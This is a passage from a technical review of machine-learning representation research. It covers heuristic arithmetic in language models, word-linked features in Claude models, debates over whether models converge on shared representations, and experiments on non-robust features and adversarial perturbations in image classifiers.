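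When the team switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy on the prompts that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on other prompts. Accuracy didn't collapse, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. The team also examined versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of its training. The rules developed gradually, and the team found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

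These results are evidence against both a memorised table of answers and the step-by-step method children learn at school. The features in this case are still easy to name, since "even" and "between 150 and 180" are ordinary descriptions, but the model combines them in a way unlike the usual human method.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers defined the types of rule themselves, so they could only find patterns they had thought of. Llama3-8B also reads a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes working digit by digit harder. A model that reads one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

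Othello-GPT could also work out the board using heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found the model uses many heuristics. This is compatible with Li's result, because narrow rules could determine the state of each square and later layers could then use those states.

### Features that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for features linked to words that the model might produce later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points. They then averaged this over 1,000 texts:

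$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here h is the vector of activations, ℓ is the layer, and t and t′ are positions in the text. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction tends to make the model more likely to output "spider", now or later.

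The team tested these directions on questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. The "spider" direction was active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped its strength with that of "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal as a separate step, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "ant" direction contains some of the direction for "6".

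The model can also use the same direction for several tasks. Replacing the "France" direction with the "China" one changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to those for China. This would be unexpected if the model used a separate word association for each question. However, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, or 101 at double strength.

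These word-linked features are a small part of what the model computes, accounting for at most 10% of the variation in its activations. They matter for some tasks and not for others. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the team replaced the feature for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it must have used other information about the language for that task.

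The team used average activations, rather than the vocabulary, to build directions for the unstated middle steps. They split each direction into a word-linked part, typically 10 to 15% of its variation, and a remainder. Swapping the word-linked part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in 6% when the team kept the word-linked part from changing.

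This is strong evidence against the claim that prediction can only produce word associations. It also gives little support to the view that most features match human concepts, since most of the activity lies outside the word-linked part. That activity may still be possible to name, because the method only finds directions for single tokens and could miss a concept that takes several tokens to write.

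The experiments are also compatible with the model using heuristics. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order. The model computed each intermediate result, but it could have used many narrow rules to do so.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. Anthropic also invited comments from outside experts, including a group of neuroscientists. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), reports that Anthropic was still revising its own paper while they discussed it with one of its researchers, partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it doesn't replace an independent replication of the main experiments.

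### How far different models agree

Huh and colleagues compare models by which inputs they treat as similar. For each of 1,024 pictures with captions, they find the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model. If two of the ten match, the score for that picture is 0.2. Language models that predict text better scored higher on average. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is strong.

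They also propose what the models might be converging on. In a simplified world, certain training methods produce vectors whose dot products match, up to a constant, the quantity

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, that is 50 times as often as they would by chance, so K is log 50, or about 3.9.

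The proposed endpoint is therefore itself a set of statistics about what occurs together. Unlike those in the surface-statistics account, these statistics describe events in the world, which both pictures and text reflect. Such statistics can also match human perception. Huh and colleagues used how colours occur together in images, and separately in language, to recover roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. However, their proof assumes that every observation captures the whole event, and a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows.

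Several papers from 2026 dispute how much the models agree. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that with only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When they searched among 15 million pictures and captions, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while scores for pairs of models of the same kind stayed stable. With more choices, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues accept that 0.008 is still far above chance among 15 million items, but say that it shows agreement about broad categories, whereas models with the same representation would also agree about details.

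Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures depend on network size. As Koepke and colleagues summarise the result, correcting for this removes most of the evidence for overall convergence but leaves agreement about close neighbours. They reply that in a set of about a thousand items, even close neighbours reflect only broad categories.

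Some of the similarity may also come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones. Gröger's team found this measure to be sensitive to network size, so the exact figures should be read with caution. But untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so high similarity on this measure isn't by itself evidence of a shared model of reality.

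*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the convergence hypothesis needs a stronger criterion for what a representation is about, because without one, spurious correlations could pass for representations. For example, two classifiers that both sort photographs by fur could agree perfectly even if neither had a feature for dogs.

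## Image patterns that predict labels but that people cannot see

Classifiers can sort photographs by features that people can see, such as fur. Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers also use patterns that people can't see, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing these patterns. On this account, a perturbation that changes a classifier's label from "dog" to "frog" adds a faint pattern that really is more common in photographs of frogs.

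If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial inputs exploit patterns that recur in new images, and a network that ignored these patterns would lose accuracy. Many earlier explanations instead attributed adversarial inputs to quirks of high-dimensional spaces or to overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training images that don't recur in new ones.

### Useful, robustly useful and non-robust features

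An input feature f is ρ-useful if its usefulness, the average of y · f(x) for labels y of 1 or −1, is at least ρ, for some ρ above zero. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here δ is a perturbation, and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to the image x. The symbol inf denotes the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) that any of them can produce, which corresponds to the most damaging change to that image. The number γ is a level of usefulness that the feature keeps on average under attack. A useful non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero on ordinary images, but its average under attack is negative, so the attack makes it point to the wrong label.

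Robustness depends on the budget, so one feature can be robust under a small budget and non-robust under a larger one.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task with both kinds of feature. Each input has one strong value, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many faint values, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero. If there are 10,000 faint values with means of 0.03 or −0.03, each has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time because averaging reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01.

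If an attacker can change every value by up to 0.06, the strong value drops from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The mean of the faint values drops from 0.03 to −0.03, so their average now predicts the right label about 0.1% of the time.

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong value | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Average of the faint values, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Small changes add up here just as they do in a linear unit that reads a whole photograph, but in this task the sum also carries real information about the label. Standard training has no reason to avoid it. If a classifier takes a weighted vote of its features,

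$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

then its loss depends on how well the total predicts y, and no term penalises a feature for being easy to change.

Real images can also contain features like this average. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) breaks CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs down into simple linear patterns. The patterns with fine detail were less useful and less robust than the others. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, but adding up many of the weak ones produced a feature that was.

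### Rebuilding images from a robust network's features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues had no direct way to remove them, so they used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 (for pixel values between 0 and 1).
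2. Take a training image x and record g(x), the network's activations just before the output.
3. Pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, so that the distance between its activations and g(x) becomes as small as possible.
4. Give the resulting image the label of x.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images.

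Because the starting image is random, whatever remains of it has no connection with the label, so only the features that the robust network computes should still predict the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| Training images | Training method | Clean images | Attacked, budget 0.25 | Attacked, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
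| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never trained on attacked images, but it classified almost half of them correctly at the smaller budget. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps barely lowered that figure. How vulnerable a network is after standard training therefore depends heavily on the features available in the training images. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images didn't just encode the first network's weights.

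The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap arises because the rebuilt images differ from ordinary ones. Under the weaker attack, the new network's accuracy was about 62% on test images rebuilt in the same way, compared with 48% on ordinary test images.

The procedure resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. It shows that images can pass a robust network's features to another network, but doesn't directly show that the original photographs contained useful non-robust features.

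### Training on labels that look wrong

A second experiment tests for those features directly. The team trained a standard network and used it to build a new training set. For each image, they chose a target class and ran a 100-step attack to make the network predict that class, changing the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.5 shifts each colour value by about 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. They labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "frog". They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

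In one version they chose the target class at random for each image. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so the target for every dog image, for example, was "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. Results on Restricted ImageNet are harder to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 original categories that make up its nine broad groups are dogs. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

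*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a published reply to comments, explains why this result counts against treating the perturbations as mere errors. Suppose the first network had put a large weight on a property that doesn't help predict the labels of new photographs. An attack could exploit that property, and a second network could learn it from the altered images, but that network would then fail on ordinary test images. The second network succeeded, so the perturbations must have contained something that also predicts the labels of unaltered photographs.

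A network can learn different things from the visible content of the images in the random and fixed versions. With random targets, visible features are unrelated to the labels at first, but the attack can shift them slightly towards the target. For example, if a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack shifts it by 0.1, then half the images labelled "cat" are cats at 1.1 and half are dogs at −0.9, for an average of 0.1. The average for images labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network can learn to use the feature from this small difference and then apply it to clean images, where the feature has its full strength.

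*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect by training a linear classifier on only the robust features of the random-target set. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, so robust features explain some of the success of training on that set. A better classifier might have shown a larger effect.

With fixed targets, the visible features of dogs predict "frog" throughout the training set, and a small perturbation can't reverse that association. A network that learns from these features will classify ordinary dogs as frogs. So Goh's classifier got only 6.81% after training on this set, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% in the table is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, because the network reached it even though the visible features predicted the wrong labels.

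Ilyas and colleagues also found that the fixed-target network gave the shifted answer, such as "frog" for a dog, on 16.2% of test images. When they instead built the fixed-target set by attacking a robust network, the attack added few useful non-robust features. A network trained on that set gave the shifted answer 65.5% of the time and the correct one 5.8% of the time.

This experiment partly addresses a gap in the formal definition. Goh showed that a mixture of a robust useful feature and a useless non-robust one can count as a useful non-robust feature. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part, and the new network would then learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a network relying on these mixtures would have failed the fixed-target test. They accept that the definition still needs work.

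### What the wrong-label result says about concepts and signals

Ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict labels for new images, even though people don't notice when those patterns change. A network can learn these patterns and rely on them more than on visible features that predict the training labels just as consistently. High accuracy on test images is therefore weak evidence that a network's features match human concepts.

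A standard network may still have features that match patterns people can see. The second network's training set was unusual because the visible and invisible patterns disagreed, whereas in ordinary training they agree and a network can use both. The second network's 43.7% accuracy also doesn't measure how much of a standard network's 95.3% accuracy depends on non-robust features, since either robust or non-robust features alone might be enough to classify many photographs.

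The experiments also do not show what the patterns are. Some could be very faint traces of things people have words for, such as a greenish tint or a fine texture, because "non-robust" means only that a perturbation within the budget can reverse the feature's usefulness.

Finally, the definitions concern input features, and the wrong-label test doesn't measure activations. A single direction inside the network might add up evidence from ears, fur and an invisible pattern. Activation along it would be high for most dogs, and a perturbation could lower it without changing the ears. The question of whether that direction represents a concept or a signal would then have no simple answer. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, an explanation that mentions only things people recognise will leave out part of what the model uses.

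### Two ways of measuring a small change

Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes count as small. Ilyas and colleagues study this with two classes whose inputs follow Gaussian (normal) distributions. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x has mean yμ and covariance Σ, which describes how much inputs of the same class vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

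$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right)$$

Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to directions in which the inputs vary little. The Mahalanobis distance uses this weighting to measure a change in standard deviations of the data. The attacker's budget uses Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally and serves as a proxy for what people consider a small change.

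Suppose each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and two values whose means have the same sign as the label. The first value has a mean of 2 or −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best classifier adds 2 times the first value to 300 times the second and predicts the sign of this score. It is right 99.98% of the time. A typical input with y = 1 scores 13. Lowering its first value by 0.06 reduces the score by 0.12, but lowering its second value by 0.06 reduces the score by 18 and changes the prediction. Both changes have the same Euclidean size, but the first is 0.06 standard deviations and the second is six. If an attacker can change each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.06, accuracy falls to about 8%.

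For a simplified attacker who pays a penalty of strength C for larger changes, Ilyas and colleagues calculate how much the attack adds to the loss. With d directions and a variance σ in each, it comes to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2 - d$$

With C = 2 and variances of 2 and 2, the increase is 1.56. With variances of 3 and 1, which have the same total, it is 3.44. The increase is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, because the two measures of distance then agree. (The loss here measures how well the estimated distributions fit the data, not the share of wrong answers.)

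Adversarial training leaves the estimated mean as it is, but replaces each variance by a larger one:

$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}}$$

Here λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. When λ is 100, the first variance in the example rises only from 1 to 1.02, while the second rises from 0.0001 to 0.011. The weights change from 2 and 300 to about 1.96 and 2.7. Clean accuracy falls to 97.9%, but accuracy under the same attack rises from about 8% to 97.4%.

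The angle between the weights and the direction from one class to the other is also much smaller, at 53° instead of 89°. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that in real networks, the pixels with the most effect on the loss tend to trace edges and other visible parts of the picture if the network is robust, but look like noise if it is standard. Ilyas and colleagues offer the smaller angle as a reason for this difference.

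The example shows that vulnerability can arise without overfitting, since the standard classifier is the best possible one for these data. The thesis still depends on the wrong-label experiment because the example can't show that photographs have the same structure.

### Why a perturbation can fool several networks

Non-robust features would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs are exposed to the same faint patterns, and using those patterns reduces the training error of both. A perturbation that changes such a pattern can then mislead either network.

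To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images, made by attacking a ResNet-50. Some designs learned more from these images than others, and so did better on ordinary test images. When trained normally, those designs were also easier to fool with perturbations made for the ResNet-50, as the thesis predicts. But with only five designs, the relation could have another cause, such as a general similarity to the ResNet-50. Perturbations might also transfer if different networks store their features in similarly overlapping directions.

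Some adversarial perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such perturbations in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs". Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

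### The cost of ignoring useful patterns

If non-robust features help with ordinary images, a network that ignores them should lose accuracy. In their artificial task, Tsipras and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. Let p be the probability that the strong value is right, and let e be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs. If the attacker can shift each value by at least twice the mean of a faint one, then

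$$\text{accuracy under attack} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

When p is 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19 times the error rate on clean inputs. A classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right on 96% can reach at most 76%. To do better than 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to follow the faint values in some cases where the strong value is wrong, and the attacker can fake the faint values. More training data wouldn't remove the limit, because it comes from the task itself.

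They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where they trained and attacked each robust network with the same budget. Their standard network correctly classified 92.20% of clean images but less than 1% of attacked images at every budget in the table.

| Budget (maximum norm) | Robust network, clean | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

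Training on clean and attacked images in equal parts raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.72%, but accuracy under attack fell to 37.56%.

One objection is that accuracy and robustness can't conflict in principle, because people recognise objects accurately and aren't fooled by these perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because they don't use the brittle features. But the proof that the two goals conflict covers only tasks with a particular structure. Ilyas and colleagues describe another task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training fails to find it. When training images were scarce, adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images, most clearly on MNIST.

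How much accuracy robust models lose on real photographs also depends on the methods. The best robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is nearly as accurate as the standard model on clean images, but Bunzel still found an average loss when comparing similar designs. Nobody has shown how much of that loss is unavoidable.

### A test on biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the wrong-label experiment on five sets of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They attacked each image towards a random class with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, then trained a new network on the altered images. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight.

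The new networks did well above chance on all five datasets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would get 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would get 50%.

The team also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, and tested both on pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage.

| Images and network | Ordinary | Damaged | Attacked |
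|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| Tissue slides, robust | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| Retinal scans, robust | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 points. It improved accuracy on damaged images in every set except the chest X-rays. A hospital that changes its scanner might therefore prefer the robust network, even though it scores lower on images like those it trained on. Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' loss of accuracy on damaged images to their use of non-robust features. But they didn't train the standard networks on damaged images, and they note that doing so might narrow the gap.

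In the wrong-label part of the study, Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so their perturbations may have added faint traces of visible features, as Goh found for CIFAR-10. Some of the 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides could come from those traces. A fixed-target version, which the CIFAR-10 experiment included, would show how much accuracy remains without them. All the images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, far less detailed than those doctors use.

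## Whether these patterns belong to the data or to one model

The wrong-label experiment showed that some perturbations contain patterns that predict the labels of unaltered photographs. But a perturbation could instead exploit a quirk of the one network it targets, in which case it would contain nothing another network could learn. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran, then at Harvard and OpenAI, set out to build perturbations of this second kind.

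### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

An ordinary targeted attack makes whatever changes lower the network's loss for the target class. Nakkiran points out that some of these changes may add real features of the target. If planes usually appear against a blue background, for example, an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To prevent this, he trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights, and searched for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

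$$L(f, x', y_{\text{target}}) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

Here f is the network under attack, fᵢ are the ten others, and y is the correct label. The sum is small when the attacked network gives the target label and the other ten still give the correct one. A bluer background would push all eleven networks towards "plane", so the search has to find a change that fools only the attacked network.

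On CIFAR-10, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary ones (99.6%). When he tried them on a newly trained network, they produced the target label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations.

He then repeated the fixed-target version of the wrong-label experiment. The table shows how the new networks classified ordinary test images.

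| Perturbations in the training set | Correct label | Shifted label ("frog" for a dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

In "Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too", Preetum Nakkiran trained networks on perturbed images labeled with the wrong class. The networks learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels, and they classified almost no unmodified test images correctly. So a perturbation can fool a network without containing any useful feature.

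The rows for ordinary perturbations also qualify a claim by Engstrom and colleagues that networks trained on the fixed-target set learn the invisible patterns better than the visible ones. That was true in their own experiment, but in the first row of the table, the network predicted the shifted label more often than the correct one. Which patterns a network learns better seems to depend on the attack and its budget. Even so, visible features can't explain why that network got 23.7% right, so the evidence for useful non-robust features still stands.

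Engstrom's group agree that Nakkiran's perturbations are bugs, and think this evidence supports their own view. Nakkiran designed the perturbations only so that they would not transfer between networks, yet new networks also learned nothing useful from them. The group had earlier compared how much a network learns from perturbations with how easily they fool it, and Nakkiran's result fell on the same trend line.

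Nakkiran's images also help to answer an objection that Eric Wallace raised in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment in the same exchange. Each altered image and its new label record one of the first network's answers, and Wallace suggested that a second network might be able to reconstruct the first from enough of these answers, whatever they were based on. Nakkiran's images record such answers too, but the networks trained on them failed.

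Nakkiran also built a task in which the vulnerability can't come from the data. Every image is all black (−1) or all white (1), with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell the two colours apart even if an attacker shifts every pixel by up to 0.9. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A shift of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

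Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can define a function that matches it on all natural images but differs from it on perturbed ones. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, this function is a useful non-robust feature, so every data set has such features, and saying that a particular data set has them tells us nothing about it. Engstrom and colleagues concede a related point, that a pattern may predict the label in the data and yet be learnable only by certain designs of network.

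### How many perturbations are of each kind

In January 2026 Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how often a standard attack finds bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different seeds and averaged the copies' outputs. They then measured how much a perturbation changes this average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathrm{JS}\left(\bar f(x), \bar f(x')\right)}{\text{average JS between unaltered images of the two classes}}$$

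JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score near 0 means the copies hardly react to the perturbation, so the perturbation works only on the attacked network. A score of 1 means the copies' outputs change as much as they would between real images of different things, for example a dog and a frog.

The table gives the results for a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns count only successful attacks.

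| Budget (maximum norm) | Accuracy under attack | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, bugs make up between a quarter and two thirds of successful attacks, depending on the cutoff. The team think that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, so no cutoff is correct. At 8/255, the attack almost always changes something that the copies also use. Bugs still exist at larger budgets, since Nakkiran's search succeeded on nearly every image at 8/255, but the table shows the results of an ordinary attack, which isn't steered away from shared patterns.

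The two kinds of perturbation also behave differently when someone flips, crops, slightly rotates or recolours the altered image, as the team did in training. With ordinary perturbations, limited to 16/255, the network still gave the target label 95.1% of the time. With those made by Nakkiran's method, it did so only 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

They also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it cut the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%, and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But it did not increase the perturbation needed to change the features that the copies share, which averaged about 3/255. Adversarial training raised that average to about 13/255.

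Crawford's team assume that whatever the copies share comes from the data. But the copies also share a design and a training procedure, so an artefact in Buckner's sense, produced by the way such networks process photographs, could fool all of them. The wrong-label test partly checks for this. Networks trained on ordinary perturbations classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, the figures were 11.3% and 7.8%. But an artefact that reliably accompanies photographs of dogs would also predict the label, so it could pass this test too.

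Another of their results suggests that the data alone don't determine which features a network uses. They trained a network in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from a robust network. It got 2.0% right under attack at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network got 61.6%. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had a score below 0.10, so most changed patterns that the copies also used. The network had apparently learned non-robust features from images meant to contain none. The team conclude that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the data set.

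Vulnerability also depends on chance in training. *Certified* robustness counts only the images for which a program can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a gap of 83% between the highest and lowest results from ten random seeds, and cites for comparison a gap of 0.5% in the ordinary accuracy of ImageNet networks trained from 50 seeds. If the data alone determined vulnerability, the seed should make much less difference. Some of this spread may come from the proofs, though, because a network can resist attacks and still be hard to analyse.

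### Whether a real pattern has to help every training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that non-robust features help a network that learns from labels, but doubt that this makes the features real. A meaningless mark added to every training picture of a dog would also predict "dog". They argue that truly useful features should also help networks that learn in other ways.

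They tried three self-supervised methods, which learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar vectors to differently distorted versions of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. The team trained networks by each method on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, both taken from supervised networks. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the class, and calculated

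$$\text{relative usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training on these images}}{\text{accuracy after training on ordinary images}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across supervised training and the three other methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. For a method that reaches 80% accuracy with ordinary images, 0.307 corresponds to about 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures, non-robust features scored 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with diffusion. Robust features scored 0.880 with supervised training and 0.861 with diffusion.

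A contrastive network trained on non-robust features from another contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network trained on the same features reached only 18.71%. Adversarial perturbations also transferred well between three supervised architectures but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

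The comparison isn't quite fair to non-robust features, because the team changed the pictures under different limits in the two sets. They could change each picture in the robust set without limit, so it could come to resemble its label. In the non-robust set, they kept changes within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, so a picture labelled "frog" might still look like a dog. A supervised network is trained to predict that label, which only the faint pattern added by the changes predicts. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so the network is much more likely to represent the visible dog. It may therefore have scored low because it didn't learn the pattern, even if the pattern was in the pictures.

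The comparison with an added mark is also misleading, because non-robust features predict the labels of untouched photographs and a mark added to the training pictures does not.

The separation between methods is also a matter of degree. Li's team attacked a contrastive network and measured the accuracy of a classifier built on it, which was 78.51% without an attack. Perturbations aimed at the full contrastive loss lowered accuracy only to 70.31%, while those aimed at successively simpler versions of that loss lowered it to 59.76% and 33.20%. Perturbations aimed directly at the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

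A pattern is in the data if it predicts the labels of new, unaltered photographs, whichever training methods pick it up. Usefulness across training methods therefore seems the wrong test of this. That test is better suited to judging whether a feature matches a human concept, since people use the same concept for many tasks, and non-robust features do badly on it.

When Mouton and colleagues trained networks on only the non-robust features of medical images, accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged test images fell to slightly above chance in every dataset except the chest X-rays. Even if these patterns are in the data, most of them may belong to images of a certain quality rather than to diseased tissue.

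Robust features fail a similar test. Li and colleagues trained networks on images rebuilt from a robust network, then attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 3.52% with supervised training and 0.23% with contrastive learning. Consistent with this, Crawford's team later found that non-robust features return when a network trains on such images.

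### Small parts of things that people can see

Non-robust features may be less strange than adversarial perturbations make them look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Such a part predicts the label well, but it is so small that a slight change to the image can imitate or erase it, and it is unrecognisable out of context.

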